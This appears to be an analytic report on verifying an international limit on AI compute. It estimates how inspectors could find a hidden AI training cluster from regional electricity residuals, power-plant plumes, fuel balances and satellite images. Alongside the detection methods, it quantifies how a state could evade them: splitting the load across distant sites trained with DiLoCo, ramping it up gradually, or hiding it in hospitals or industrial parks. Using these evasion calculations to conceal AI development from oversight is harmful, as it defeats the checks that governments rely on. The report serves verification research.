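A land-based reactor would need a heavy containment building, guarded fences and years of visible construction. It would also have to release about 610 MW of heat. If it used river or sea water and warmed it by 10 °C, it would need about 15 cubic metres a second, and analysts could look for the warm plume in infrared satellite images. States without nuclear weapons must also declare their reactors to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors account for the fuel, so a secret reactor would usually break a second agreement. The recognised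 nuclear-weapon states can keep military reactors out of those inspections, so a reactor at a naval base is more plausible there, especially for a cluster much smaller than 300 MW.

### One more plant among many

The spread of private generation helps a host state in one respect, because a gas plant beside a data centre no longer looks unusual. But the American total is still small enough to check. If the 20.7 GW operating or under construction came in 300 MW plants, there would be about 70 of them, and the inspector could ask who owns each one and who buys its power.

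A cluster would be harder to detect inside an industrial park that already has its own power. Indonesia's Weda Bay park has 4,540 MW of coal capacity, and the cluster would need less than 7% of it. If a smelter had cut production, the state might not have to build new power plants. In August 2025 PT Gunbuster Nickel Industry, one of Indonesia's largest nickel producers, reportedly ran at 30–40% of capacity and left 12 of its 25 production lines idle. If coal deliveries to such a park recovered while nickel shipments didn't, the inspector would have a reason to visit. But working out who was using the power could take a long time in a park with dozens of companies.

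How much a state gains by leaving the grid depends on its size. In a small country, an on-site plant would keep a noticeable load out of the national statistics, but the plant itself would stand out because there are few other large power stations, and outsiders can estimate its output from satellite images. In China, nobody could find the cluster's electricity use in the national statistics anyway, so a separate plant would only give inspectors a chimney, a coal pile and a cooling system to look for.

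A separate plant would also need a plausible customer for its electricity. A smelter takes in ore or alumina and ships metal, and a cement works ships cement. A cluster ships no bulk product, so a site that burned 3,250 tonnes of coal a day and sent out only ash would be hard to pass off as a factory.

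## Spreading the load across several regions

A host state could also divide the cluster into smaller sites and connect each one to the public grid in a different region. Ten sites drawing 30 MW each would use the same 2.63 TWh a year as the 300 MW example, and the state would not need to build a power station or close a smelter. The inspector would then have to look for ten small increases in regional electricity use instead of one large one.

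### Training one model at distant sites

Spreading the load is useful only if the sites can still train a large model together. In the simplest method, each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of the training data. After every step, the sites combine their changes and update all the copies, so they need very fast links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run at 23 American sites joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Exchanging data would add at most 5% to the training time, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. NVIDIA has tested a similar method between two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a model trained across many sites.

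Newer methods can use much slower links. In DiLoCo, developed at Google DeepMind, each site takes many training steps alone before sharing its changes. A later version sends the model in pieces and rounds the shared numbers to 4 bits, which reduces the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold, according to Clark in *Import AI 398*. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in April that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. At 4 bits per parameter, sending one copy of that model over such a link would take 10 to 24 seconds, and sending a trillion-parameter model would take 13 to 33 minutes.

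The method behind that run, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), lets each site continue training without waiting for the others, and the resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. But the team used only thousands of real chips and simulated larger numbers. By comparison, a single 30 MW site would hold roughly 14,000 to 18,500 H100s.

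Splitting a run can also waste computing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo reduces performance as much as dividing the computing by 1.5. If that trend holds, ten 30 MW sites would do the work of one 190 MW site. Dedicated fibre would avoid most of this loss, but someone would have to lay or lease it. A host state with 300 MW of chips could therefore probably spread them over ten sites if it accepted the lost computing or paid for fibre.

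### Predicting a region's electricity use

An inspector can't recognise an extra 30 MW without an estimate of what the region would have used anyway. Analysts make such estimates by fitting a statistical model to past years. *A Cross-Domain Approach to Analyzing the Short-Run Impact of COVID-19* (2020) predicted daily electricity use in American regions from temperature, humidity, wind speed, the calendar and economic growth. Its aim was to work out how much electricity people would have used without the pandemic. Whatever such a model fails to predict is the residual:

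residual = reported consumption − predicted consumption

If the model predicts an average of 3,400 MW for a hot Tuesday and the region reports 3,490 MW, the residual is 90 MW. A hidden site would raise the residual, but so would humid weather or a new factory that the model doesn't include.

The best inputs for a model depend on the period it covers. *Real-time estimation of the short-run impact of COVID-19 on economic activity* (2020) left out electricity prices because it covered only a few months. Over several years, high prices can close factories, so an annual model needs to include prices. Economic data may add little to a short-term forecast. In *News and Load* (2024), adding GDP, inflation and unemployment improved a model of electricity demand in Britain's East Midlands by 1.3%, while adding social information extracted from text improved it by 7.4%.

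That British model also used past electricity consumption, as many forecasting models do. An inspector should fit the model to years before the suspected start and give it no later consumption data. Otherwise, its predictions would include the hidden load as normal demand. Myllyvirta and Qin's model of wind and solar output has the same problem.

### Errors in published models

Hourly models have large errors. *DemandCast* (Steijn, Goli and Antonini, 2025) trained a model on data from 56 countries, some divided into regions, and tested it on the most recent year from each place. The average error was 9.2%. In the Canadian province of Alberta, the error rose from 5.5% in the training years to 19.4% in the test year, so a model that fits old data well can still predict poorly.

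DemandCast is also limited because it predicts what share of the year's electricity a region uses in each hour, then multiplies that share by the annual total. A constant hidden load that is already in the total only makes the daily pattern slightly flatter. In a region that averages 3,000 MW and falls to 2,000 MW at night, a 30 MW site would raise the night-time low from 66.7% to 67.0% of the average, which is too small a change for a model with a 9% error to detect.

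Monthly forecasts are more accurate. *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* (2020) covered 35 European countries and reports an average error of 4.7% in February, the hardest month to predict. The method in *An Error Correction Mid-term Electricity Load Forecasting Model Based on Seasonal Decomposition* (2023) had average errors of 2.3% and 2.4% on two datasets.

Annual errors are smaller still. AEMO's *Forecast Accuracy Report* (2024), from the operator of Australia's main electricity market, compares five years of forecasts for five regions with customers' actual consumption. Most forecasts were within 3%, although the original 2021–22 forecast for Victoria was 8.4% too low. With AEMO's revised forecasts for that year, the average error across all 25 forecasts is 2.3%.

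| Period | Forecast | Average error | The same error in a 3,000 MW region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | DemandCast, all test regions | 9.2% | 276 MW |
| Month | Great Britain, 2014 | 8.1% | 243 MW |
| Month | 35 European countries, February | 4.7% | 142 MW |
| Year | Five Australian regions | 2.3% | 69 MW |

The calculation below uses a standard deviation, which gives large errors more weight than a simple average does. For the Australian forecasts, the equivalent standard deviation is about 3%, or 90 MW in a region that averages 3,000 MW.

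### What splitting does to the signal

Let P be the hidden load, N the number of regions it is spread over, and s the standard deviation of each region's residual. If the whole cluster is in one region, the signal is P/s, the number of standard deviations by which the cluster raises that region's residual.

If the host splits the load equally among N regions, each region's signal falls to P/(Ns). But the inspector can add up the residuals from all the regions. The hidden loads sum to P, while the random errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the sum is s√N. The pooled signal is therefore P/(s√N), a factor of √N lower than if the whole load were in one region.

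The table applies this to the 300 MW example and ten regions that average 3,000 MW each. The last column assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the inspector sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

| Test | Hidden load | Standard deviation | Signal | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster in one region | 300 MW | 90 MW | 3.3 | 95% |
| One of ten regions | 30 MW | 90 MW | 0.33 | 9% |
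| All ten regions added together | 300 MW | 285 MW | 1.05 | 28% |

The 95% chance of finding the single cluster applies to an inspector who already suspects the right region. An inspector checking all ten regions would need a stricter alarm threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, and the chance would drop to about 78%. Spreading the load lowers it further, to 28%.

Adding the ten residuals is the same as checking the regions' combined consumption. The cluster would use 1% of that total, and the standard deviation of the combined residual is just under 1% of it.

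Smaller regions would help the inspector considerably. Suppose the host publishes figures for 100 districts that average 300 MW each, still with errors of 3%. A 30 MW site would then stand out by 3.3 standard deviations in its own district. Even with an alarm threshold strict enough to limit false alarms across 100 districts, the inspector would expect to find about five of the ten sites. Errors that small may be possible, at least for short-term forecasts. *A generalised multi-factor deep learning electricity load forecasting model for wildfire-prone areas* (2023) reported an average error of 3.2% for eight local networks in Victoria. Annual errors could be much larger, because one new factory can change a district's total. With errors of 10%, the site would stand out by only 1 standard deviation.

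### Errors that regions share

The √N rule assumes that one region's error has nothing to do with another's. But a heatwave or a recession usually affects several regions at once. If every pair of regions has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the sum becomes

s × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ).

With ten regions, the combined standard error is 547 MW if the regional errors have a correlation of 0.3, instead of 285 MW if they are independent. The pooled signal falls to 0.55 standard errors, and the chance of detection to about 14%. Spreading the cluster therefore weakens the test sixfold, compared with about threefold for independent errors.

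Australia's results suggest this is a real problem. After 2023–24, AEMO accounted for the error caused by weather, rooftop solar, large factories and other known factors, and classed the rest as an unexplained residual. In all five regions, customers had used more electricity than the known factors could explain.

| Region | Unexplained consumption, 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| Queensland | 5.0% |
| South Australia | 4.2% |
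| Victoria | 3.8% |
| New South Wales | 1.9% |
| Tasmania | 0.6% |

Five independent errors would all have the same sign one time in 16, so a single year doesn't prove a shared cause. But several of AEMO's possible explanations, such as households switching from gas to electric heating faster than expected, could apply in more than one region. Across the whole market, the residual was about 6.1 TWh, more than enough to power two 300 MW clusters. The year before, it was only 0.4% of consumption.

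Queensland's residual alone was 2,723 GWh, slightly more than the cluster in the example would use in a year. AEMO suspects that humid weather and an unexpected rise in business connections caused it. An inspector who treated any unexplained 2,600 GWh as evidence of hidden computing would have raised a false alarm.

Comparing regions can remove some of the shared error. If a heatwave raises consumption in every region by 2% more than the model predicts, subtracting the average residual removes that 2%. But if the host has put 30 MW in each of its ten regions, subtracting their average removes the cluster too. The inspector would need to compare them with places that have no hidden sites, such as neighbouring countries with similar weather and industry, and allow for differences between the economies.

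### Sudden and gradual growth

A load that starts suddenly is easier to find than one that grows slowly, because the inspector can compare the weeks before and after. Any fixed error in the model affects both periods and cancels out. *Tracking GDP in real-time using electricity market data* (2020) used a similar comparison to measure the effect of the 2020 lockdowns in Europe and found falls of 10–15% during the strictest weeks. In a 3,000 MW region, switching on the whole cluster would raise consumption by 10%, but a 30 MW site would raise it by only 1%.

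Even the pandemic's effect on electricity demand wasn't always easy to detect. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) corrected regional demand for the weather and found that the model's error was only slightly smaller than the change being measured. For one small grid area in Florida, the corrected figures suggested that demand had gone up.

Averaging over more days reduces the error, but by less than it would if daily errors were independent. Hot weather tends to last, and *Real-time estimation of the short-run impact of COVID-19 on economic activity* warns that this makes residuals on nearby dates similar. The next table compares the 30 days before a load starts with the 30 days after, assuming that daily residuals have a standard deviation of 90 MW and that errors are independent between regions.

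| Information in each 30-day period | Standard deviation of the change | 300 MW in one region | 30 MW in one region | Ten 30 MW sites starting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 independent days | 23 MW | 12.9 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Equivalent of 3 independent days | 73 MW | 4.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The last three columns give the signal in standard deviations. If the whole cluster is in one region, it is visible whether or not the weather persists much. The ten smaller sites are visible only if they start together and the weather doesn't persist much. If they start months apart, the inspector doesn't know which dates to compare.

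A gradual start removes the step. Suppose a region's consumption normally grows by 2% a year, or 60 MW. A 30 MW site that expands evenly over three years would raise the growth rate to 2.3%, which could be mistaken for slightly stronger economic growth. Expanding the whole cluster there over the same period would raise it to 5.3%, which would need an explanation.

The size of the region matters, as American figures show. According to the EIA's *Commercial electricity demand grew fastest in states with rapid computing facility growth* (2024), commercial electricity use in North Dakota rose by 2.6 TWh, or 37%, between 2019 and 2023. The EIA attributed the increase to large computing facilities. It almost exactly matches the annual use of the 300 MW example, but is less than a fifth of Virginia's increase in TWh.

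Virginia's commercial electricity sales were nearly 30 TWh higher in 2025 than in 2019. The EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) lists electric vehicles and the electrification of buildings among the causes, along with data centers. An inspector would have to estimate how much each cause added to within a few terawatt-hours to detect a hidden cluster.

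More years of data don't solve the problem of gradual growth, because averaging removes only random errors. If errors were independent from year to year, averaging over ten years would make up for splitting the cluster over ten regions, and the pooled signal would return to 3.3. But if the model's baseline is 1% too low in all ten regions, their combined consumption will seem 300 MW too high every year, just as it would with the cluster there.

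Baselines are sometimes wrong. British electricity demand fell from 2010 to 2013 but rose unexpectedly in 2014, and every model tested in *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* underestimated demand that year.

Meter readings from individual customers are a better way to find the cause of a change in demand than regional totals. On the day of Victoria's highest demand in the summer of 2023–24, part of the Portland aluminium smelter was out of service, which reduced the load by 280 MW. AEMO could correct its figures for this because it had metering data. The drop would have been hard to identify from the regional total alone, since peak demand across the market can vary by thousands of megawatts at the same temperature.

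### How many other sites look similar

Customer records would let the inspector search directly for the AI sites by looking for flat loads. Chips in a long training run draw nearly constant power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. But many ordinary customers also have a flat load, and the number similar in size to the AI sites grows quickly as those sites get smaller. Short swings in a cluster's power are a separate clue, which grid instruments might record.

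Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in 2023, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low, because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. The EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

The table divides the 300 MW example into smaller and smaller sites. Its third column extends Epoch AI's estimate of the performance lost with DiLoCo, so the figures are rough, especially for thousands of sites.

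| Sites | H100s at each | Equivalent load at a single site | Ordinary customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 300 MW | 140,000–185,000 | 300 MW | Aluminium smelters, the largest data centres |
| 10 of 30 MW | 14,000–18,500 | 190 MW | Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chip factories |
| 100 of 3 MW | 1,400–1,850 | 120 MW | Large hospitals, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 3,000 of 0.1 MW | 50–60 | 60 MW | Supermarkets, smaller telecom sites |

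At 30 MW per site, the list of large electricity customers is still short enough to check. A country might have a few hundred of that size, and most could show an inspector a paper machine or a licence to run a data centre. A register that starts at 50 MW, like the one for PJM, would miss these sites, so an AI agreement would need a lower threshold.

At 3 MW, the candidates include hospitals and cold stores, which run medical equipment or refrigeration all night. The inspector could rule out many of them by comparing each customer's electricity use with its business. A cold store's use should rise in summer, for example, and a hospital's should be roughly proportional to its number of beds. But the inspector could miss a cluster inside a working hospital or telephone exchange, because it would add to a load that already had an explanation.

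Koopmanschap and Barten find nothing in the power use of a 0.1 MW site that would distinguish it from the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States. However, the host would need 3,000 such sites, equal to 10–30% of the world's estimated data centres above 0.1 MW, and would lose about four fifths of the cluster's useful computing. The regional test would also detect the cluster just as easily if all the sites were in the same ten regions, because each region's consumption would still rise by 30 MW.

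## Estimating real generation from power plants and fuel

The host state publishes the regional figures, so it can falsify them. An inspector can estimate the country's electricity generation separately, from satellite images of its power plants or from the fuel they burn. If that estimate is well above the official figure, the state may be hiding some of its generation.

### Adding up the plants

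The inspector starts with a list of power plants and their capacities, then estimates each plant's capacity factor, which is its actual output divided by what it would produce at full power all year. A 1,000 MW plant with a capacity factor of 0.6 generates

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.6 = about 5.26 TWh a year.

Suppose the invented country from earlier runs the 300 MW cluster on public power and reports generation of 120 TWh instead of the true 122.6. An inspector who knew every capacity factor exactly would calculate:

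| Plants | Capacity | Capacity factor | Annual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 16,000 MW | 0.60 | 84.1 TWh |
| Gas | 5,000 MW | 0.40 | 17.5 TWh |
| Nuclear | 2,000 MW | 0.88 | 15.4 TWh |
| Hydropower | 1,600 MW | 0.40 | 5.6 TWh |
| Total | 24,600 MW | | 122.6 TWh |

The inspector then subtracts 7 TWh for the plants' own use and 8 TWh for network losses, and adds 1 TWh of net imports. That leaves 108.6 TWh for customers, but the state's accounts show only 106 TWh, and the missing 2.6 TWh is the cluster's electricity use.

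Each adjustment adds uncertainty. If the inspector knows network losses only to within 10%, the estimate could be off by 0.8 TWh. Trade is easier to check because neighbouring countries record it too. Ember's *Data Methodology* covers free national datasets on net imports, generation, demand and capacity.

The comparison can't catch a cluster whose electricity the state has recorded under another sector, because the reported generation is then correct.

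### Lists of power plants

For *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024), Couture, Alvara and colleagues built a worldwide list of plants that burn fuel. They merged several inventories because every existing one had missing, outdated or conflicting information. Their main sources were the EIA's survey of American generators, Global Energy Monitor's trackers, the World Resources Institute's Global Power Plant Database, and a commercial database from S&P Global. For reactors, an inspector could use the Power Reactor Information System of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

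| Inventory | Coverage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Global Energy Monitor | Coal units from 30 MW, gas units from 50 MW in most countries | Omits smaller units |
| Global Power Plant Database | About 35,000 plants of all types in 167 countries | Last release in 2021 |
| S&P Global | Individual units worldwide, with cooling and pollution equipment | Available only under licence |
| EIA survey | Grid-connected American plants from 1 MW | One country |
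| IAEA reactor database | Power reactors worldwide, with annual output | Relies on reports from member states |

Even an inspector who measures every listed plant accurately will underestimate total generation if the list is missing a plant. The three Indonesian units that Global Energy Monitor listed late had a combined capacity of 1,080 MW, more than three times what the cluster needs.

Some databases also estimate each plant's output, but an inspector should be careful with these estimates. Most countries don't report generation by plant, according to the World Resources Institute's *Estimating Power Plant Generation in the Global Power Plant Database*. The institute's models estimate the missing figures partly from the country's average output per megawatt for each fuel. If a state understates its national generation, that average falls too, and the plant estimates will add up to roughly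 the false total.

### Signs that a plant is running

Coal, nuclear and many gas plants boil water to drive a turbine, then have to get rid of the leftover heat. Many large plants release it through tall, curved cooling towers, which give off white plumes of water vapour. Coal plants with wet scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the exhaust, also produce a white plume at the chimney. Both plumes are easier to see than smoke, since a modern plant's exhaust is nearly transparent. But they fade in hot, dry weather, and Couture and colleagues discarded scrubber images taken at 32 °C or above.

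A power plant cooled by seawater or river water may have no visible plume, so the inspector would use infrared images to look for the warm water it discharges, as they would for a secret reactor.

Satellites can also measure carbon dioxide by the sunlight it absorbs. Analysts work out how much more of the gas the plume contains than the surrounding air, then multiply by the wind speed to get tonnes per hour. A 10% error in wind speed therefore causes a 10% error in the emissions estimate. RenewEconomy's *Nowhere for polluters to hide* describes a test at Bełchatów, a coal plant of about 5,000 MW in Poland. Researchers compared readings from two NASA instruments between 2017 and 2022 with emissions calculated from the plant's known daily output.

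Few plants are that large, and good readings are rare. Couture and colleagues cite an earlier study that obtained only twenty readings from fourteen plants over about four years, because the satellite measures a narrow strip and cannot take readings through cloud. Carbon dioxide from soils and forests also obscures emissions from smaller power plants.

Nitrogen dioxide is easier to detect than carbon dioxide because it lasts only hours in the air, so a fresh plume stands out. But the amount emitted per megawatt-hour depends on the burners and pollution controls, so a plant that installs better controls can cut its nitrogen dioxide sharply without generating less. The gas is therefore better for locating a plume than for measuring a plant's output. *Improving Power Plant CO2 Emission Estimation with Deep Learning and Satellite/Simulated Data* (2025) combines data on both gases, using simulated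 plumes from around Berlin and satellite readings at 71 power plants.

Analysts can separately check a coal plant's generation by estimating the size of its coal pile from photographs taken at different angles. A 1,000 MW plant at full power burns about 10,800 tonnes a day, so a 30-day reserve is about 325,000 tonnes. A 5% error would be 16,000 tonnes, or five days of coal for the 300 MW example. That is accurate enough over a month, when the cluster would need about 98,000 tonnes. Deliveries are harder to measure, but they matter because a pile stays the same size if trains replace the coal as fast as the plant burns it. Analysts would need frequent images of the railway, or the shipping records if the coal comes by sea.

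### Estimating output from plumes

In 2018 Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank in London, used plumes to estimate how much China's coal plants were running, because it wanted to know which ones were losing money. Quartz's *Satellite images show coal power plants are likely to be bad business* explains that China published plant usage only the following year. Carbon Tracker worked out from the plumes how long each plant was on, then estimated its output with a machine-learning model trained on American and European plants, whose real output it could look up.

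Carbon Tracker's *40% of China's coal power stations are losing money* gives the model's accuracy as 91% in the United States and 92% in the European Union. Those figures are for capacity factors "aggregated at local levels", so errors at individual plants were probably larger. Carbon Tracker then applied the model to more than 1,000 Chinese plants with a combined capacity of about 1,000 GW, and estimated that they ran at less than half of that capacity.

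When Carbon Tracker ran the model on older images, its estimates came out slightly above the Chinese government's figures. This could happen if the state understated its generation, but also if the model slightly overestimated generation from Chinese plumes. A 1,000 GW fleet running at half capacity generates about 4,400 TWh a year, so a difference of 1% would be enough to power about 17 clusters of 300 MW.

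Climate TRACE uses a more elaborate version of this method. Couture and colleagues trained its models on 74 plants with cooling towers and 99 with wet scrubbers, in the United States, Europe and Australia. They matched images from three satellite systems to each plant's reported output within the hour before the image was taken. One set of models estimates from a single image whether the plant is on and how hard it is running. Another combines those results into an average capacity factor for the previous 30 days.

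The models are better at detecting whether a plant is on than at measuring its output. On a scale where guessing "on" every time scores 0.5 and a perfect result is 1, the cooling-tower models scored 0.93–0.96 with the two better satellite systems. They scored only 0.74–0.78 on plants that didn't meet the training criteria or were in Türkiye. A false report that a plant is closed is therefore easier to detect than an understatement of its output.

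The typical error in annual generation was 1.75 TWh per plant across 236 plants in 17 countries, or two thirds of what the cluster uses in a year. Typical errors in capacity factor ranged from 0.12 to 0.24 by region, and the estimates for Australia were too low by 0.12 on average. This may be because the satellites pass over in the morning, so the models must estimate a plant's output at night from patterns at mostly American and European plants.

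Most plants have no usable plume. Only 4% have the equipment to produce one, though these plants emit about 43% of the carbon dioxide from fossil-fuel power (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025, *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*). For the rest, Climate TRACE assumes the average capacity factor for their country and fuel. Such averages normally come from national statistics, so an inspector would have the same problem with them as with the World Resources Institute's estimates.

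Lancellotti and colleagues also report a newer validation against measured emissions in the United States, Europe, Australia and India. Across 7,163 plants, the average error was 1.25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Coal plants would emit about 2.4 million tonnes to power the cluster, so the average error is about half the emissions the inspector is trying to detect.

In *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions*, Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2024) compared Climate TRACE's American estimates with their own dataset, which uses chimney measurements and fuel records. Gurney part-owns a company that distributes this dataset, but the underlying measurements come from federal agencies. The table gives their results for 2019.

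| Climate TRACE method | Plants | Average difference per plant | Standard deviation | Difference in total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumes | 65 | −1.1% | 46% | −5.8% |
| National averages | 1,726 | −50% | 118% | −14% |

National averages work badly because plants that burn the same fuel can be used very differently. Almost a third of the American gas plants ran at about 2% of their capacity, while Climate TRACE assumed 33%. The plume method was much better on average, but fewer than half of its estimates were within 20% of the comparison figure. The shortfall across those 65 plants was about 23 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as coal plants would emit to power almost ten clusters.

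In November 2026, Climate TRACE released monthly estimates through September, long before most countries publish an annual energy balance. But some monthly figures aren't new observations. Lancellotti and colleagues explain that Climate TRACE splits some annual figures into months using standard patterns, and fills some gaps with data from the same month of an earlier year. Climate TRACE's *Data Licensing, Schema, and Citation Guide* (2026) describes a confidence rating for each plant's capacity factor, which an inspector could use to discard the least certain estimates.

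### Working from fuel

The inspector can also start with the fuel supply. For coal, the calculation is:

coal burned for power = coal mined + imports − exports − increase in stocks − coal used elsewhere

generation = coal burned for power × heat content × plant efficiency

Suppose, as in the earlier fuel example, that the invented country gets all its electricity from coal. It mines 55 million tonnes, imports 6 million and exports none. Stocks grow by 0.9 million tonnes, and factories and homes burn 6 million. That leaves 54.1 million tonnes for power plants. At 21 gigajoules per tonne and 38% efficiency, they generate

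54.1 million t × 21 GJ/t × 0.38 = 432 million GJ, or about 120 TWh.

Estimating the coal supply can reveal a power plant that is missing from every inventory, because the plant still needs coal from mines or imports. With the cluster running, power plants would need another 1.19 million tonnes of coal. The inspector can check imports against exporters' records and estimate mine output from satellite images or railway traffic.

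But small mistakes in the other inputs matter just as much. The table shows how much each one would change the estimate if both hosts used only coal.

| Mistake | 120 TWh host | 10,000 TWh host |
|---|---|---|
| Heat content of 21.5 GJ per tonne instead of 21 | 2.9 TWh | 240 TWh |
| Plant efficiency of 39% instead of 38% | 3.2 TWh | 260 TWh |
| Coal burned for power overestimated by 2% | 2.4 TWh | 200 TWh |

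Any of these errors could hide the cluster in the small host country, or suggest one of about the same size where none exists. In the large host country, changing the assumed power plant efficiency by one percentage point shifts the estimate by as much electricity as a hundred clusters use.

Errors like these are easy to make. Coal's heat content varies between seams and falls when the coal is wet. Countries also measure it in two ways, depending on whether they count the heat carried off by water vapour in the exhaust. The two measures differ by about 5% for coal, or 6 TWh in the small host. Efficiency depends on a plant's age and design, and it drops when the plant runs below full power. The inspector also needs reliable figures for stocks. China's coal revision showed that these can be hard to get even without deliberate deception.

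Gas has a more predictable heat content, partly because buyers often pay for the energy it contains. But homes and factories use a lot of it, so the inspector has to separate their share from what power plants burned.

For nuclear power, the inspector multiplies the fuel used by its burnup, the heat each tonne produces before the operator removes it. At a typical burnup of 45 gigawatt-days per tonne and 33% efficiency, a tonne of fuel generates about 0.36 TWh. Operators load fuel in batches, often 12 to 24 months apart, so the estimate is more accurate over several years than over one. Capacity factors are easier to guess for reactors than for coal plants, since most reactors run close to full power between refuelling stops. If a state reported that a 1,000 MW reactor had averaged 60% of its capacity when it had averaged 90%, the hidden 300 MW would be enough to supply the whole cluster.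 But the inspector would expect an explanation for the low figure, such as a long repair, and could check the cooling-tower plume or the warm-water outlet during the supposed shutdown.

### How the errors add up

Errors at individual plants combine in the same way as the regional forecasting errors discussed earlier. If a country has 100 equal plants, and the inspector's estimate for each has an independent error of 10%, the total has an error of

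10% ÷ √100 = 1%.

But if the inspector assumes that every coal plant is 3% more efficient than it really is, the estimated total is 3% too high, whether there are 100 plants or 10,000. An independent error of 1% and a shared error of 3% combine to √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2%.

Gurney and colleagues' results illustrate both cases. For the 65 plants with plume estimates, a standard deviation of 46% implies an error of about 5.8% in the average, so the observed difference of −1.1% could easily be due to chance. For the 1,726 plants with national averages, chance would explain a difference of only about 2.8%, but the observed difference was −50%. Adding more plants of the same kind would not have removed it.

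In a country generating 100 TWh a year, the independent errors come to 1 TWh and the shared error to 3 TWh. The combined error of 3.2 TWh is larger than the cluster's 2.63 TWh. Without the shared error, the cluster's use would put the total 2.6 standard deviations above the expected value, which would be worth investigating.

In a country generating 10,000 TWh, the same percentages give an independent error of 100 TWh, as much as 38 clusters use, and a shared error of 300 TWh, as much as 114 use. A real country of that size has far more than 100 plants, which would reduce the independent error. With 10,000 equal plants, that error would be 10 TWh, still almost four clusters' use, but the shared error would remain 300 TWh. To detect the cluster at two standard deviations, the inspector would need to estimate national generation with a standard error of about 0.013%.

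Comparing one year with the next can help in the smaller country because it removes any shared error that stays constant. The independent errors leave an uncertainty of about 1.4 TWh in the change, so the cluster would stand out by 1.9 standard deviations in its first full year. But a change in coal quality or an unusually dry year with fainter plumes could change the shared error.

### Looking at one plant or an isolated grid

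The same measurements are far more useful when the inspector has a smaller area to check. The next table compares a 10% error at each plant with the 46% spread that Gurney and colleagues found for plume estimates, assuming a shared error of 3% throughout. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the cluster would add to the expected output.

| Where the inspector looks | Annual generation | With 10% plant errors | With 46% plant errors |
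|---|---|---|---|
| Large country, 10,000 plants | 10,000 TWh | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Small country, 100 plants | 100 TWh | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Isolated grid, 5 plants | 10 TWh | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| One plant | 4 TWh | 6.3 | 1.4 |

If the error were 10%, the cluster would be obvious on the isolated grid or at the single plant. Plume estimates alone aren't accurate enough, because with a 46% error the cluster would look suspicious at best. Getting to 10% would probably also require coal delivery data and stockpile measurements, which an inspector could feasibly collect for five plants but not for thousands.

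The cluster's electricity use is also easier to detect at a smaller plant. Supplying the cluster would raise a 500 MW plant's capacity factor by 0.6, which is 2.5 to 5 times the typical error that Couture and colleagues found. At a 4,000 MW plant, the increase would be only 0.075, which is less than the error.

An inspector also doesn't need trade figures for an isolated grid, because no electricity crosses its borders. In the 1950s the CIA studied the power system of the Urals, a single Soviet region, to estimate how much electricity the nuclear plants there used.

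After finding that a plant generates 300 MW more than its operator reports, an inspector still has to identify who uses the extra power. A load that size needs high-voltage lines, which the inspector can follow from the plant in satellite photographs. On an isolated grid with five power stations, the lines lead to a short list of substations.

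## Checking reported electricity use against night-light images

Plumes and fuel help an inspector estimate how much electricity a country generates. Night-time satellite images partly show how people use it, since streets, homes and factories turn some of it into light. Economists already use these images to check governments' growth figures. The host state can't edit the images, because American agencies run the main satellites and publish the data.

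### What the satellites record

The older images come from the US Air Force's Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), whose sensors were designed to detect clouds by moonlight and picked up city lights as a by-product. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) explains how American government scientists turned the readings into annual images. They discarded nights with bright moonlight, cloud, auroras or forest fires and averaged the rest, typically about 39 nights a year. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 63, so a city centre that has reached 63 can't appear any brighter. The sensors' sensitivity also changed from time to time, and the data doesn't record when.

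A newer sensor, the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), has flown since 2011 and is now on three satellites. Its readings are in physical units, so an analyst can compare one year with another. One of the three sensors lost some sensitivity after launch, but NASA's *VNP46A1* describes a year-by-year correction.

| | DMSP | VIIRS |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data | 1992–2013 | 2012 onwards |
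| Detail | About 2.7 km | About 500 m |
| Local time of overpass | 8:30–10 pm | Usually 1–4 am |
| Main products | Annual averages | Daily, monthly and yearly images |

NASA's Black Marble product turns VIIRS readings into estimates of artificial light, usually within three to five hours. *Black Marble User Guide (Collection 2.0)* (Wang, Román and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software first removes light scattered by the air, then subtracts moonlight reflected from the ground. It estimates the reflected moonlight from the Moon's brightness and from daytime images that show how strongly each place reflects light, with separate reflection values for snow. It also adjusts for trees that block streetlights. Cloud blocks the satellite's view, so the software flags cloudy pixels and fills some gaps with data from other nights. An inspector studying a particular night would need to check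 those flags.

Each satellite sees a place for only a moment each night. Energy for Growth Hub points out that a power cut appears in the data only if it is happening at that moment.

### Predicting electricity use from light

Analysts usually add up all the light in a country and fit an equation like this one, from Falchetta and Noussan (2019), in *Interannual Variation in Night-Time Light Radiance Predicts Changes in National Electricity Consumption*:

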